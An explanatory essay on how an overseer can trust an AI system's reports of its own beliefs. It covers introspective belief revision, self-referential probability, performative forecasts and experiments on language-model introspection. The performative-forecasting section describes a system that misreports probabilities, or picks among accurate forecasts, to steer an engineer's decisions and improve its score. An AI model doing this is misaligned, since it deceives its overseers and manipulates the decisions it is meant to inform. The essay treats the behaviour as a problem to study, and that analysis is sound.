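| What the system might believe at 2:05 | As a belief about 2:00 | As a belief about 2:05 |
|---|---|---|
| "The valve is faulty" | True | True |
| "I do not believe that the valve is faulty" | True | False |

News normally concerns the agent's state before it heard the news. Success and Preservation then apply to beliefs about that earlier state, where they cause no problem. At 2:05 the system believes that the valve was faulty at 2:00 and that it did not believe so at the time. Both beliefs are true, so they don't conflict. The engineer's remark causes no problem either, because the system can accept it as a description of itself before she spoke.

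Lindström and Rabinowicz admit that their theory has a serious gap. It determines what the system should believe at 2:05 about 2:00, but not what it should believe at 2:05 about 2:05, which is what the engineer will usually want to know. To close the gap, the theory needs rules for carrying beliefs forward from the old state to the new one.

They suggest carrying forward all beliefs about the plant, as well as the absence of a belief, because a change of mind does not change the plant. Many beliefs about beliefs should carry forward too. In their example, someone who learns about the weather in Sweden should still believe that he believes the earth is round. But "I do not believe that the valve is faulty" should not carry forward once the system has learned about the valve, and they could not give a general rule for which beliefs about beliefs to carry forward.

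The distinction does not help with one kind of instruction. An engineer might tell a system to reorganize its beliefs so that it believes of its *new* state that the valve is faulty and that it does not believe this. No consistent system can comply. Lindström and Rabinowicz call a sentence describing such a state a doxastic blindspot ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"), since it can be true but the agent cannot consistently believe it. They mention a computer as an apt example of something that might receive such instructions. An engineer who edits a system's memory directly could create the problem by accident, for instance by saving "The valve is faulty and you do not believe it" as a standing description in the present tense.

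### Segerberg's alternative

Krister Segerberg, who developed the formal language in which these paradoxes arise, had a different solution, which Enqvist and Olsson (2013) describe and criticize in *Segerberg on the Paradoxes of Introspective Belief Change*. He proposed that an agent that learns A should revise its beliefs by "A, and I believe A". When the technician calls, the system takes in "The valve is faulty, and I believe that it is". This contradicts its old belief that it does not believe the valve is faulty, so Preservation no longer protects that belief.

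The same problem can recur with beliefs about beliefs, when a system ends up believing "I believe that the valve is faulty, but I do not believe that I believe it". Segerberg avoids this by choosing a background logic in which no consistent agent can start in a state that leads to such a belief. One such logic requires agents to have consistent beliefs and, whenever they believe something, to believe that they believe it. He accepts that "The valve is faulty, and I do not believe it" is a blindspot, and that revising one's beliefs by it leads to inconsistency.

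Enqvist and Olsson grant that this works for reflective agents, but they see no independent reason for the new definition. Someone can learn that it is raining without also learning "I believe that it is raining". The objection seems especially strong for a monitoring system, which may record thousands of readings an hour without forming any belief about what it believes.

Enqvist and Olsson prefer to distinguish the situation before learning from the situation after it, and they find this distinction in three separate theories, by Lindström and Rabinowicz, Giacomo Bonanno, and Johan van Benthem. In Bonanno's theory, each belief carries a number for the time at which the agent holds it. Van Benthem's theory distinguishes what an agent believes on a supposition from what it would believe after learning that the supposition was true. Enqvist and Olsson show how to translate van Benthem's theory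 into Lindström and Rabinowicz's, and that theory into Bonanno's, so that valid arguments remain valid. They count it in the approach's favour that people who started from such different places arrived at the same solution.

Van Benthem's distinction also matters for conditional reports. At 2:00 the engineer could ask, "Supposing the valve is faulty, do you believe that it is?" The system should answer no, because it has no view, whatever the state of the valve. If she instead asks, "If you learned that the valve was faulty, would you believe that it was?", it should answer yes. She can use a conditional report as a forecast of how the system would change its mind about pumps and valves, but for questions about the system's own beliefs she has to ask for the forecast directly.

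### Dating belief reports

The engineer should therefore date every belief report she records, not just conditional reports and stated probabilities, and remember that it may be out of date once the system learns anything new. An undated "The system has no view about the valve" may become false within minutes, and nothing anyone finds in the plant will contradict it.

When beliefs are probabilities, a missing date can also mislead the system itself. Suppose that at 2:00 its credence in a valve fault is 0.7, and it is certain that its credence is 0.7. A test then shows that the sensor works, and conditionalization raises its credence in a valve fault to 0.875. But conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so if the system also applied the rule to sentences about itself, it would remain certain that its credence is 0.7. Certainty that its credence at 2:00 was 0.7 would be harmless, because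 that is still true after the test.

The rule also applies to what she tells the system about itself. The system can learn, and keep believing, that "At 2:00 you did not believe that the valve was faulty." A date alone may not be enough if she doesn't know what the system has learned since then, including from her own question. If she asks about a valve that nobody had mentioned, the system may infer that somebody suspects it, and its answer then describes beliefs that her question helped to form.

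### Questions about the answer itself

Dating a report does not help when the question is about its own answer. Suppose the engineer asks, "Will you answer this question with a probability below one half?" and accepts only a number. Every number the system could give is wrong by at least one half. For example, answering 0.3 makes the correct probability 1, and answering 0.8 makes it 0.

Under the Brier score, the system's best answer is exactly 0.5, for a loss of 0.25. But a system that has decided to answer 0.5 knows that the event will not happen, so 0.5 is not its credence. The question causes this mismatch, so an overseer should not count the answer as evidence of dishonesty. If she allowed a sentence as well as a number, the system could explain that it will answer 0.5 and that the event will therefore not happen.

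The system's private credence is quite stable in this case, and only its answer causes trouble. In a harder case, the proposition is about the credence itself. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, discusses a sentence that is true exactly if its own probability is not at least one half. She adapts a more realistic version from Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and Alice cannot fake it. She will therefore get the promotion exactly if her credence that she will get it is below one half. An overseer who could measure an AI system's credences could put it in Alice's position by giving it control of the valves only if it did not expect to get control.

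Suppose Alice knows that her boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below one half, and suppose she always knows her own credences. If her credence is at least one half, she can be certain that she won't be promoted, so it should be 0. If it is below one half, she can be certain that she will be promoted, so it should be 1. No credence therefore satisfies both the laws of probability and the principle that she is certain of her own credences.

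In 2013 Michael Caie argued that rational agents in such cases may have to break the laws of probability. He thought an agent should judge each set of credences by how accurate it would be in the world that would result from having it. Alice's total loss is the sum of the Brier losses for her credences in "I will get the promotion" and "I will not". If she obeys the laws of probability, her best option is 0.5 for each. She then doesn't get the promotion, and her total loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If she instead gives 0.5 to getting it and 1 to not getting it, her credences sum to 1.5, which breaks the laws of probability. She still doesn't get the promotion, but her total loss is only 0.25.

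Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's standard can even require an agent to have negative credences, or to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences, and that what it requires depends on how one measures inaccuracy. She therefore rejects it and suggests that an agent should assess possible credences from the standpoint of the ones it already has. Arguments from betting are no more successful here. She concludes that an agent in this position should not bet according to its credences, so an overseer could not learn them from its bets.

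Another response is to stop representing a belief with a single number. Campbell-Moore finds that sentences about their own probability cause less trouble if an agent's state is a set of probability functions instead of one. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about what she calls the Probabilistic Liar, a case in which an agent's credence is evidence about whether a proposition is true. An agent can't report a set of probabilities or a suspended judgement to an overseer who always demands a single number.

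Similar problems arise for plain belief, for instance with "I do not believe this very sentence". AI systems should still be allowed to represent their own beliefs. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, points out that a system needs beliefs about its own beliefs to notice what it doesn't know and has to find out, or to predict another agent that is trying to predict it. He analyses the problem by drawing a graph of which sentences depend on which others for their meaning. In such a graph, "I do not believe this very sentence" would depend on itself, while "I do not believe that the valve is faulty" would depend only on a sentence about a valve. Bolander uses these graphs to construct several theories of introspection that he proves consistent.

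### Systems that expect to be wrong

A system can run into a similar difficulty by learning about its own track record. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which is a poor guide to the truth, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong. An agent that learns it is unreliable should hold the relevant beliefs less firmly. How much less depends on how unreliable it is and what other sources it has. Egan and Elga argue that if the agent learns it is anti-reliable, the only stable response is to suspend judgement, because forming any opinion would be evidence that the opinion is wrong.

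They also prove limits on how confident an agent can reasonably be that it is mistaken about a subject. Suppose a system that knows its own credences considers the claim "I am at least 80% confident about the valve, and I am wrong". If the system is 90% confident that the valve is faulty, its credence that it is wrong is 10%. If it is exactly 80% confident, that credence is 20%. If it is less than 80% confident either way, the claim is false. Its credence in the claim therefore never exceeds 20%, whatever its track record.

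The engineer has no such limit. If the system's confident verdicts on valves have been wrong nine times out of ten, she can be 90% confident that tonight's is wrong too, and reverse it. But she should be careful about telling the system this, because if it responds properly, it will change its opinion about the valve, and her record will no longer describe the system. If she then keeps reversing its answers, she may be reversing correct ones.

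Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, disagrees with the view that it is never rational to consider oneself an anti-expert, and describes cases in which doing so makes real people more rational. The two positions may be easier to reconcile than they look, because the 20% limit depends on the system knowing its own credences, and a real system might know more about its past errors than about its current state of mind.

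### Forecasts that influence their outcome

A report can also change what it describes. Suppose the engineer asks the system each evening for the probability that the pump will be out of service the next day. If the system gives a high figure, she is more likely to take the pump offline for checks, which puts it out of service. Researchers call such a forecast performative.

Scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that a report doesn't affect the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules relies on this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine what happens without it.

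On one definition, a forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. Suppose that if the system reports a probability x that a pump will be out of service, the actual probability becomes 0.24 + 0.4x. The only fixed point is 40%, since 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.4. At least one fixed point exists whenever the probability of the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The question "Will you answer this question with a probability below one half?" has no fixed point, because the correct probability is 1 for any answer below one half and 0 for any other answer.

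However, a system that minimizes its expected Brier loss will not report 40%:

| Reported probability | Actual probability after the report | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |

A report of 20% is wrong by 12 percentage points, and the system knows it. But the low figure also makes the engineer less likely to touch the pump, which makes the outcome easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the cost of the error. If f(x) is the actual probability after a report of x, and f changes at rate s, a little calculus shows that the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

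x − f(x) = s × (x − ½).

Here both sides equal −0.12. The error disappears only if the report has no influence (s = 0) or the best report is exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such errors are typical: for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, and under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, a best report strictly between the extremes is almost never a fixed point.

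They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the reported and actual probabilities was 0.10, treating each set of five probabilities as a point. These were toy models in which the outcome depended linearly on the forecast, so the figure only roughly indicates how large such errors could be in practice.

A better scoring rule can help if there are only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But to keep the error in the pump example to about one percentage point, their rule would penalize a small misreport near two thirds nearly 30 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. They prove that any rule this accurate must have penalties that vary sharply. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee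 an arbitrarily small error. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world, and offers a simple class of two-outcome rules that discourages this in a model that includes audits.

Changing how the system learns is more promising. Developers could treat the outcomes that followed its last forecasts as fixed data, train it to match them, and repeat. If it starts by reporting 20%, the pump is out of service 32% of the time. After it is trained to report 32%, the pump is out of service 36.8% of the time. The next round raises this to 38.7%, and the forecasts approach 40%. Training never rewards the system for steering the engineer. This procedure would never settle on an answer to the question about answering below one half, because each round of training would reverse the last.

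Several different performative forecasts can all be honest. In another of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after reading the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate, so an honest system could give any of them, though the bank's customers would have a strong preference. Repeated training would reach one of the three depending on where it started. A system that chose among them for its own ends could make a run much more or less likely without stating a false probability.

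Some researchers prefer to remove the influence altogether by having the system forecast what would happen if nobody read its forecast. For example, developers could erase a few forecasts unread and score the system only on those. The engineer would then learn how likely the pump is to be out of service if she ignores the system, which may be more useful for deciding whether to check the pump.

Forecasts about her options need similar care. Suppose she asks how much the plant will produce if she shuts the line down and how much if she keeps it running, and then picks the better option. She will score only the forecast for the option she picks, so the system may do best by misreporting to steer her towards the option it can predict more easily. One proposal in the literature that Oesterheld and colleagues review is for the decision-maker to sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast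 has a chance of being tested.

These problems affect alarm diagnosis less, because the system's answer can't change which part has already failed. But the answer can change what the technician writes in the maintenance log. If he inspects only the part the system names, and writes "valve" whenever he finds some wear on the valve, the system's answers help produce the records that developers will later use to score those answers.

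## Whether language models have access to their own states

The engineer asks the system, "Is the valve faulty?" and then, "Do you believe the valve is faulty?" The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people usually answer questions like the second by thinking about the world rather than looking inward, even though such questions sound as if they are about the mind. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you think about the clouds and the forecast, just as you would if they had asked whether it will rain.

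Philosophers call this way of answering transparent, because you look through the question about your belief to the question about the weather. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) contrasts it with two other accounts of self-knowledge. On one, people know their own minds through a kind of inner sense. On the other, they infer what they think in the same way they infer what other people think.

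A language model could also answer transparently, by concluding from the sensor readings that the valve is faulty and then putting "I believe" in front of that conclusion. The self-ascription would be correct without any examination of the belief. So the engineer would learn little from her second question. If the system said "valve" only because she expected it to, it could just as easily say "I believe it's the valve".

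Thinking about the valve will not let the system work out what it would say in another situation, which preferences its training has given it, or whether a researcher has just altered its activations. Most experiments on introspection in language models test whether models can answer questions of this kind.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

A system has introspective access to a state only if the state causes the system's report by a route that doesn't depend on evidence outsiders also have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching what you do, but other people have to watch you or ask.

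The usual test is to give a second model the same evidence as the first and compare how accurately each reports on the first. If they are equally accurate, the first model probably had no additional information about itself. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* adds that the two models should have equivalent resources in training and in use, since otherwise one might be more accurate only because it had more resources.

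People do not always pass this test. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people which words had influenced their answers, and asked outsiders to guess the same thing. The two groups gave similar responses, but neither group correctly identified the words that had made a difference. Both seem to have relied on the same common sense.

A transparent answer could pass this test for introspective access, because the system's own judgement about the valve causes its report, and another model with the same readings might have judged differently. So a system can have this kind of access without monitoring itself.

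### Models that predict their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They asked about a property of the response because a model could otherwise ignore the hypothetical part of the question and complete the phrase. They did not let the models reason in writing before answering.

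Binder and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B could predict their own behaviour. Without special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

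For the comparison with an outsider, they trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose behaviour is in question | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Greater ability does not explain why Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted Llama, because GPT-4o is the more capable model. A lack of examples does not explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama barely improved after the first 10,000. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

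In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without new examples of questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. It therefore seems to have relied partly on whatever was producing its behaviour at the time, not just on a memorized description of itself.

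One possible mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model works out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then picks out the second letter. This resembles what Evans described, because the model would be thinking about mountains, not about itself. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed when the response was long. When they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

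In a failure that matters more to an overseer, Llama predicted its own behaviour slightly less well than GPT-4o did. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time. An engineer who wants to know whether her system tends to agree with people might therefore do just as well to ask another model that has been shown examples of its behaviour.

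### Judgements about language

Llama may predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o does only because the two models differ in so many ways. A fairer test would compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a nearly identical model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made such comparisons in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, including between models that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

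They took advantage of the fact that a language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. Researchers can therefore measure its preference between two sentences directly as

log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence).

Researchers can measure which of two sentences a language model gives a higher probability, and can also ask the model which is better English. For example, a model might give "The keys are lost" a higher probability than "The keys is lost", and also choose it when asked. Song and colleagues calculated how closely each model's stated preferences matched its own measured preferences and those of every other model. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

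Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. The grammar experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences, and the main analysis covered the 294 on which the models disagreed enough for introspection to be detectable. The models judged grammar well both in their answers and in their probabilities, but the correlation between a model's stated and measured preferences was never above 0.25. A model's answers also did not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched those of a near copy. The result was the same when the models were asked which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was a string of random words with no correct continuation. It also held among the largest models alone.

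They acknowledge that failing to find introspection in these models does not rule it out in larger or closed ones. The question "Which sentence is better English?" is also about English, so a model can answer it correctly from what it has learned about grammar, without drawing on the probabilities it would use when writing.

Transparent answers about belief may therefore be misleading, because the judgement a model forms when asked a question may differ from the state that guides its other actions, such as ordering spare parts.

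### Learned tendencies and preferences

Models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training, even if the training examples never described them. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. Song and colleagues report that the resulting models could describe this behaviour in statements such as "The code I write is insecure". In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald mention a similar result for models that Betley and colleagues trained to make risky decisions.

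Song and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. The models' pretraining text may already have linked unsafe code with reports of writing unsafe code, so training a model to produce the code could also have made the reports more likely, without the model detecting anything about itself.

Researchers can avoid this problem by training models on preferences that nobody could guess. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* does this with 100 fictitious characters, using a design by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues. One character, Gregor Samsa, has to choose between washing machines that differ in five attributes, including noise and price. The researchers give each attribute a random weight, and the value of a machine to Samsa is

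p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅,

where each p is a weight and each x is the machine's score on that attribute. The model sees many pairs of machines and learns to pick the one with the higher value, but never sees the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it what the weights are. They also estimate the weights implied by its choices, and compare the two.

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter model at two points in its training. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

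| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Match between its choices and the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Match between its reports and its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Nobody trained the model to report the weights, but its reports did become accurate, long after its choices did. Smaller models from the same family learned to choose about as well but could not report their weights accurately. An overseer therefore can't infer from a system's good decisions that it will describe them accurately, and one version of a system may report accurately when another does not.

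The later version seems to have stored the preferences in earlier layers of the network. The researchers suspect that this makes them available to whatever mechanisms the model already has for putting information into words. Consistent with this, a model with 14 billion parameters reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40. They also measured how far models used the same components to choose and to report. On a scale where 1 means identical use, the average was 0.34 for 32 accurate models and 0.08 for 32 inaccurate ones. This is good evidence that the accurate reports had the same source as the choices.

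It is less clear whether the models had access that an outsider lacks. The researchers recovered the weights from the choices with a standard statistical method, so anyone who saw enough choices could do the same. Binder and colleagues exclude such cases by defining introspection so that a model knows a fact this way only if a stronger model with the same training data would not report it. A model may also answer by thinking about Gregor Samsa, as it would for any other fictional character.

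### Detecting injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed models' internal states directly. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations when he asked it to talk about dust, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that "thoughts" could be injected, then added this pattern to its activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar prompt that also tells the model that half the trials are controls.

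Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported noticing something before the concept had appeared in that answer, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model could otherwise infer what had happened from its own words, such as repeated mentions of dust.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It never claimed to notice an injection in 100 control trials without one. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and other models did worse. Lindsey ran these experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not apply to current models.

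In some failed trials, the injected concept clearly affected what the model wrote but not what it reported about itself. After an injection of "ocean", for example, one response was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even in successful trials, Lindsey regards only the detection and the name of the concept as verified. The models often added that the thought felt intrusive or artificial, but they may have made this up.

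Lindsey also tested whether a model could tell what it had meant to say. He put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, and the model called the word an accident in its next answer. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its claim about its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state, and Lindsey could make the claim false by altering that state.

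An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ely Hahami and colleagues did find such a bias in their own experiments.

A model could also notice that something is unusual without noticing that anyone has changed its activations. To test for this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but both often reported injections in these trials. When the models were allowed to answer that the text had been manipulated, Llama did little better than chance and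 Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

This is a strong objection to describing the ability as awareness of internal states, at least in these models. Nobody has run the same test on the Claude models Lindsey used, and outsiders cannot inject concepts into them. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success at Lindsey's task does not establish introspection, not that models lack it.

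Lederman and Mahowald replicated the task in large open models and found two separate mechanisms. In one, a model infers that something has happened from how unusual the prompt seems. In the other, it has direct access to its internal states, but can detect only that there is an anomaly and cannot reliably identify the injected concept. A plant's system with this kind of access might detect that someone had tampered with it without being able to identify which belief had changed.

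Rubin and colleagues asked how difficult such a task is. They gave a model nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked the model which one. They also trained a simple probe to identify that sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

| Version of the 32-billion-parameter model | Probe | Model's own answer |
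|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| At release, before any training as an assistant | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the information was in the network but the model could not report it. Even on a network with random weights, the probe's accuracy was 37.2%, which is better than chance. An injection of this size therefore leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model that can report the injection's location may not be able to report much else about its own computation. The model's success also depended heavily on the injection layer. When the researchers injected the pattern six layers later, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

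An artificial injection is also unlike anything that happens when a model answers an ordinary question. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that the two situations are related, because the parts of a model that detect anomalies also helped it report signals that arose without any intervention. The paper leaves open whether models without fine-tuning have privileged access to such signals.

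### What counts as introspection

Whether these results show introspection depends partly on what the word means. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lightweight definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the description.

They give one example that fails this test and one that passes. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then claimed that it had read the poem aloud several times as part of its writing process. It could not have done this, and was probably imitating human writers. In the second, they asked Gemini whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, was high or low. Gemini noted that its recent answers had been consistent and focused, and correctly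 concluded that its temperature was low. This report was causally linked to the setting, because the setting had influenced Gemini's earlier words and those words had influenced the report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he then says he has a fever, his body temperature has caused an accurate report, but he has not introspected. On their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

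In a repeat of the temperature test, four newer models from OpenAI and Google were asked to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either. These results are good evidence that the models were judging the style of the text, but weaker evidence about introspection in general, because a language model cannot directly read its temperature setting.

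Lindsey's definition has four conditions. A report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning it would have been different if the state had been different. The state must influence the report internally, not through words the model has already written. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state. A model that says "I'm thinking about love" because a researcher has made it likely to say "love" fails this last condition.

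The definitions give roughly these verdicts:

| Result | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini describes how it wrote a poem | No | No | No |
| Gemini judges its temperature from its own text | Yes | No | No, because it relies on words it has written |
| Models predict their own short answers | Yes, if they simulate themselves | Yes, though the cost condition raises a doubt | Unclear whether they represent their own states |
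| Models report randomly assigned preferences | Yes | Doubtful, because an outsider can infer them from choices | Unclear whether they represent their own states |
| Claude detects an injected concept | Yes | Yes, if the outsider sees only text | Yes on three conditions, with indirect evidence for the fourth |

Self-prediction is doubtful evidence of privileged self-access because anyone who can ask a model what it would do in a situation can usually put it in that situation and see, which takes no more effort and is far more reliable. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of such access. A similar doubt applies to injections into a model's activations. The text the model reads contains no sign of them, but as Rubin and colleagues showed, someone who can read the activations may find them with a probe that takes little compute. A company that rents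 a model and sees only its answers could therefore learn more from the model's introspection than its developers would.

The fourth of Lindsey's conditions is the hardest to test. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies his conditions to a task in which a model has to find an altered position in a text, and it too offers only indirect evidence for this one. Singh and colleagues, who require something similar, explain why accurate reports can't show that a model meets the requirement. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became too large could detect many injections. The state would directly cause the report, but the rule would not represent its own state.

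Philosophers disagree about what counts as introspection. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova (2025) argues that lightweight accounts are too permissive and miss what is essential to it. In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that language models may be able to introspect, perhaps even better than people. An overseer can use a model's report without settling this dispute, but she needs to know whether she can learn anything from it that she could not learn more easily in another way.

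### From these results to beliefs

Most of these experiments concern short answers, preferences or injected concepts rather than beliefs. For example, a system that notices an injected thought about valves has identified a topic, which doesn't show whether it believes a particular valve is sound.

The experiment most directly about beliefs is in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. They gave models text that contradicted something the models knew, such as a passage presenting Rome as the capital of France. They then measured how easily they could decode each rival answer, Paris and Rome, from the model's internal states as it responded, and called this the belief's dominance. They sorted the results into three levels, showed the model some examples, and asked it to predict the level for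 new cases. They took successful predictions as a sign that the model was monitoring its own beliefs.

Singh and colleagues repeated the prediction task with probes that received only the model's initial encoding of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The probes did not receive the rest of the text or anything the model computed from it.

| Model and belief | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
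|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, the known fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, the contradicting claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, the known fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, the contradicting claim | 42% | 50% |

The models did no better than an outsider with very little information. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up how common the names are, since models tend to recall facts about well-known things better. If so, a model could predict how strongly it holds a belief as a stranger could, by considering how famous the subject is. The measure also differs from what an overseer would mean by belief, because a representation can be dominant while the model writes without determining its final decision.

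How relevant the other experiments are to belief depends on what a belief is. If believing that a valve is faulty means being disposed to act as if it is, then a system that says "I believe the valve is faulty" is partly predicting its own behaviour, and Binder and colleagues' results are relevant. They suggest that fine-tuned models can predict their own one-word answers better than other models can. They give much less reason to think that a system can predict how it will act over a long night of monitoring, or whether it will give way when someone questions its verdict.

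If a belief is instead an internal representation, the injection experiments are more relevant, because they test whether reports follow internal states. But researchers would have to change what a system takes to be true about the valve, not just activate its concept of a valve. If the system then began to say "I believe the valve is faulty", it would probably also begin to say "The valve is faulty", so it might be answering transparently, without any access to the belief as such.

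A system can report its belief about the valve by considering the valve rather than examining its own states. The report is accurate if the system answers the question about the valve honestly and the judgement it forms when asked also guides its other actions. Models that fail to notice injected concepts may therefore still be reliable about what they believe. But these failures do mean that asking a model what it believes about the valve adds little to asking it about the valve.

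A language model's reports of confidence may reflect its own states, because its processing may favour one answer more or less strongly. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might express this strength in words, for example by reporting 80% confidence when it gives 80% of its probability to one answer. They cite a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues that tested whether a model is better than other models at predicting which questions it will answer correctly. The results were mixed but generally positive, though the models were only about as capable as GPT-3.

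Directly testing whether a system has access to its beliefs would require a case in which it asserts one thing and believes another. For example, developers could train a system to name whatever fault an engineer suspects, then ask what it really believes. If the system merely adds "I believe" to its assertions, it would repeat the engineer's suspicion, but if it has access to its belief, it could give a different answer, provided it was willing to. The developers would still need an independent measure of the belief to know whether the answer was accurate.

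## Whether models act, and change their minds, as they say they would

An overseer who cannot look inside a system can still compare what it says with what it does. Suppose the system says it is 70% confident that the valve is faulty, then orders parts for the pump. It may have no stable belief, and may have formed one view when asked and another when ordering. It may have a stable belief that guides its orders but that it cannot access when it answers. Or its answers may be aimed at something other than reporting its belief, such as pleasing the engineer. The overseer needs to know which explanation is right. If the system has no stable belief, neither its answer nor its orders will help her much in predicting what it will do later. If it has a belief it cannot access when it answers, she should rely on the orders.

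### Stated credences and choices

Yamin and colleagues first test whether a model's choices still help to predict the truth once its reported probability is known. Suppose the plant's system reports a 70% chance that the valve is faulty for each of 100 alarms, and the valve turns out to be faulty in 70 of them.

| The system's choice | Alarms | Valve faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a new valve | 60 | 51 (85%) |
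| Does not order one | 40 | 19 (48%) |

An agent with the same credence in all 100 cases could still make different choices, out of indecision or by chance. But its choices could not pick out the faulty valves, whatever it wanted, so the test does not require specifying a utility function.

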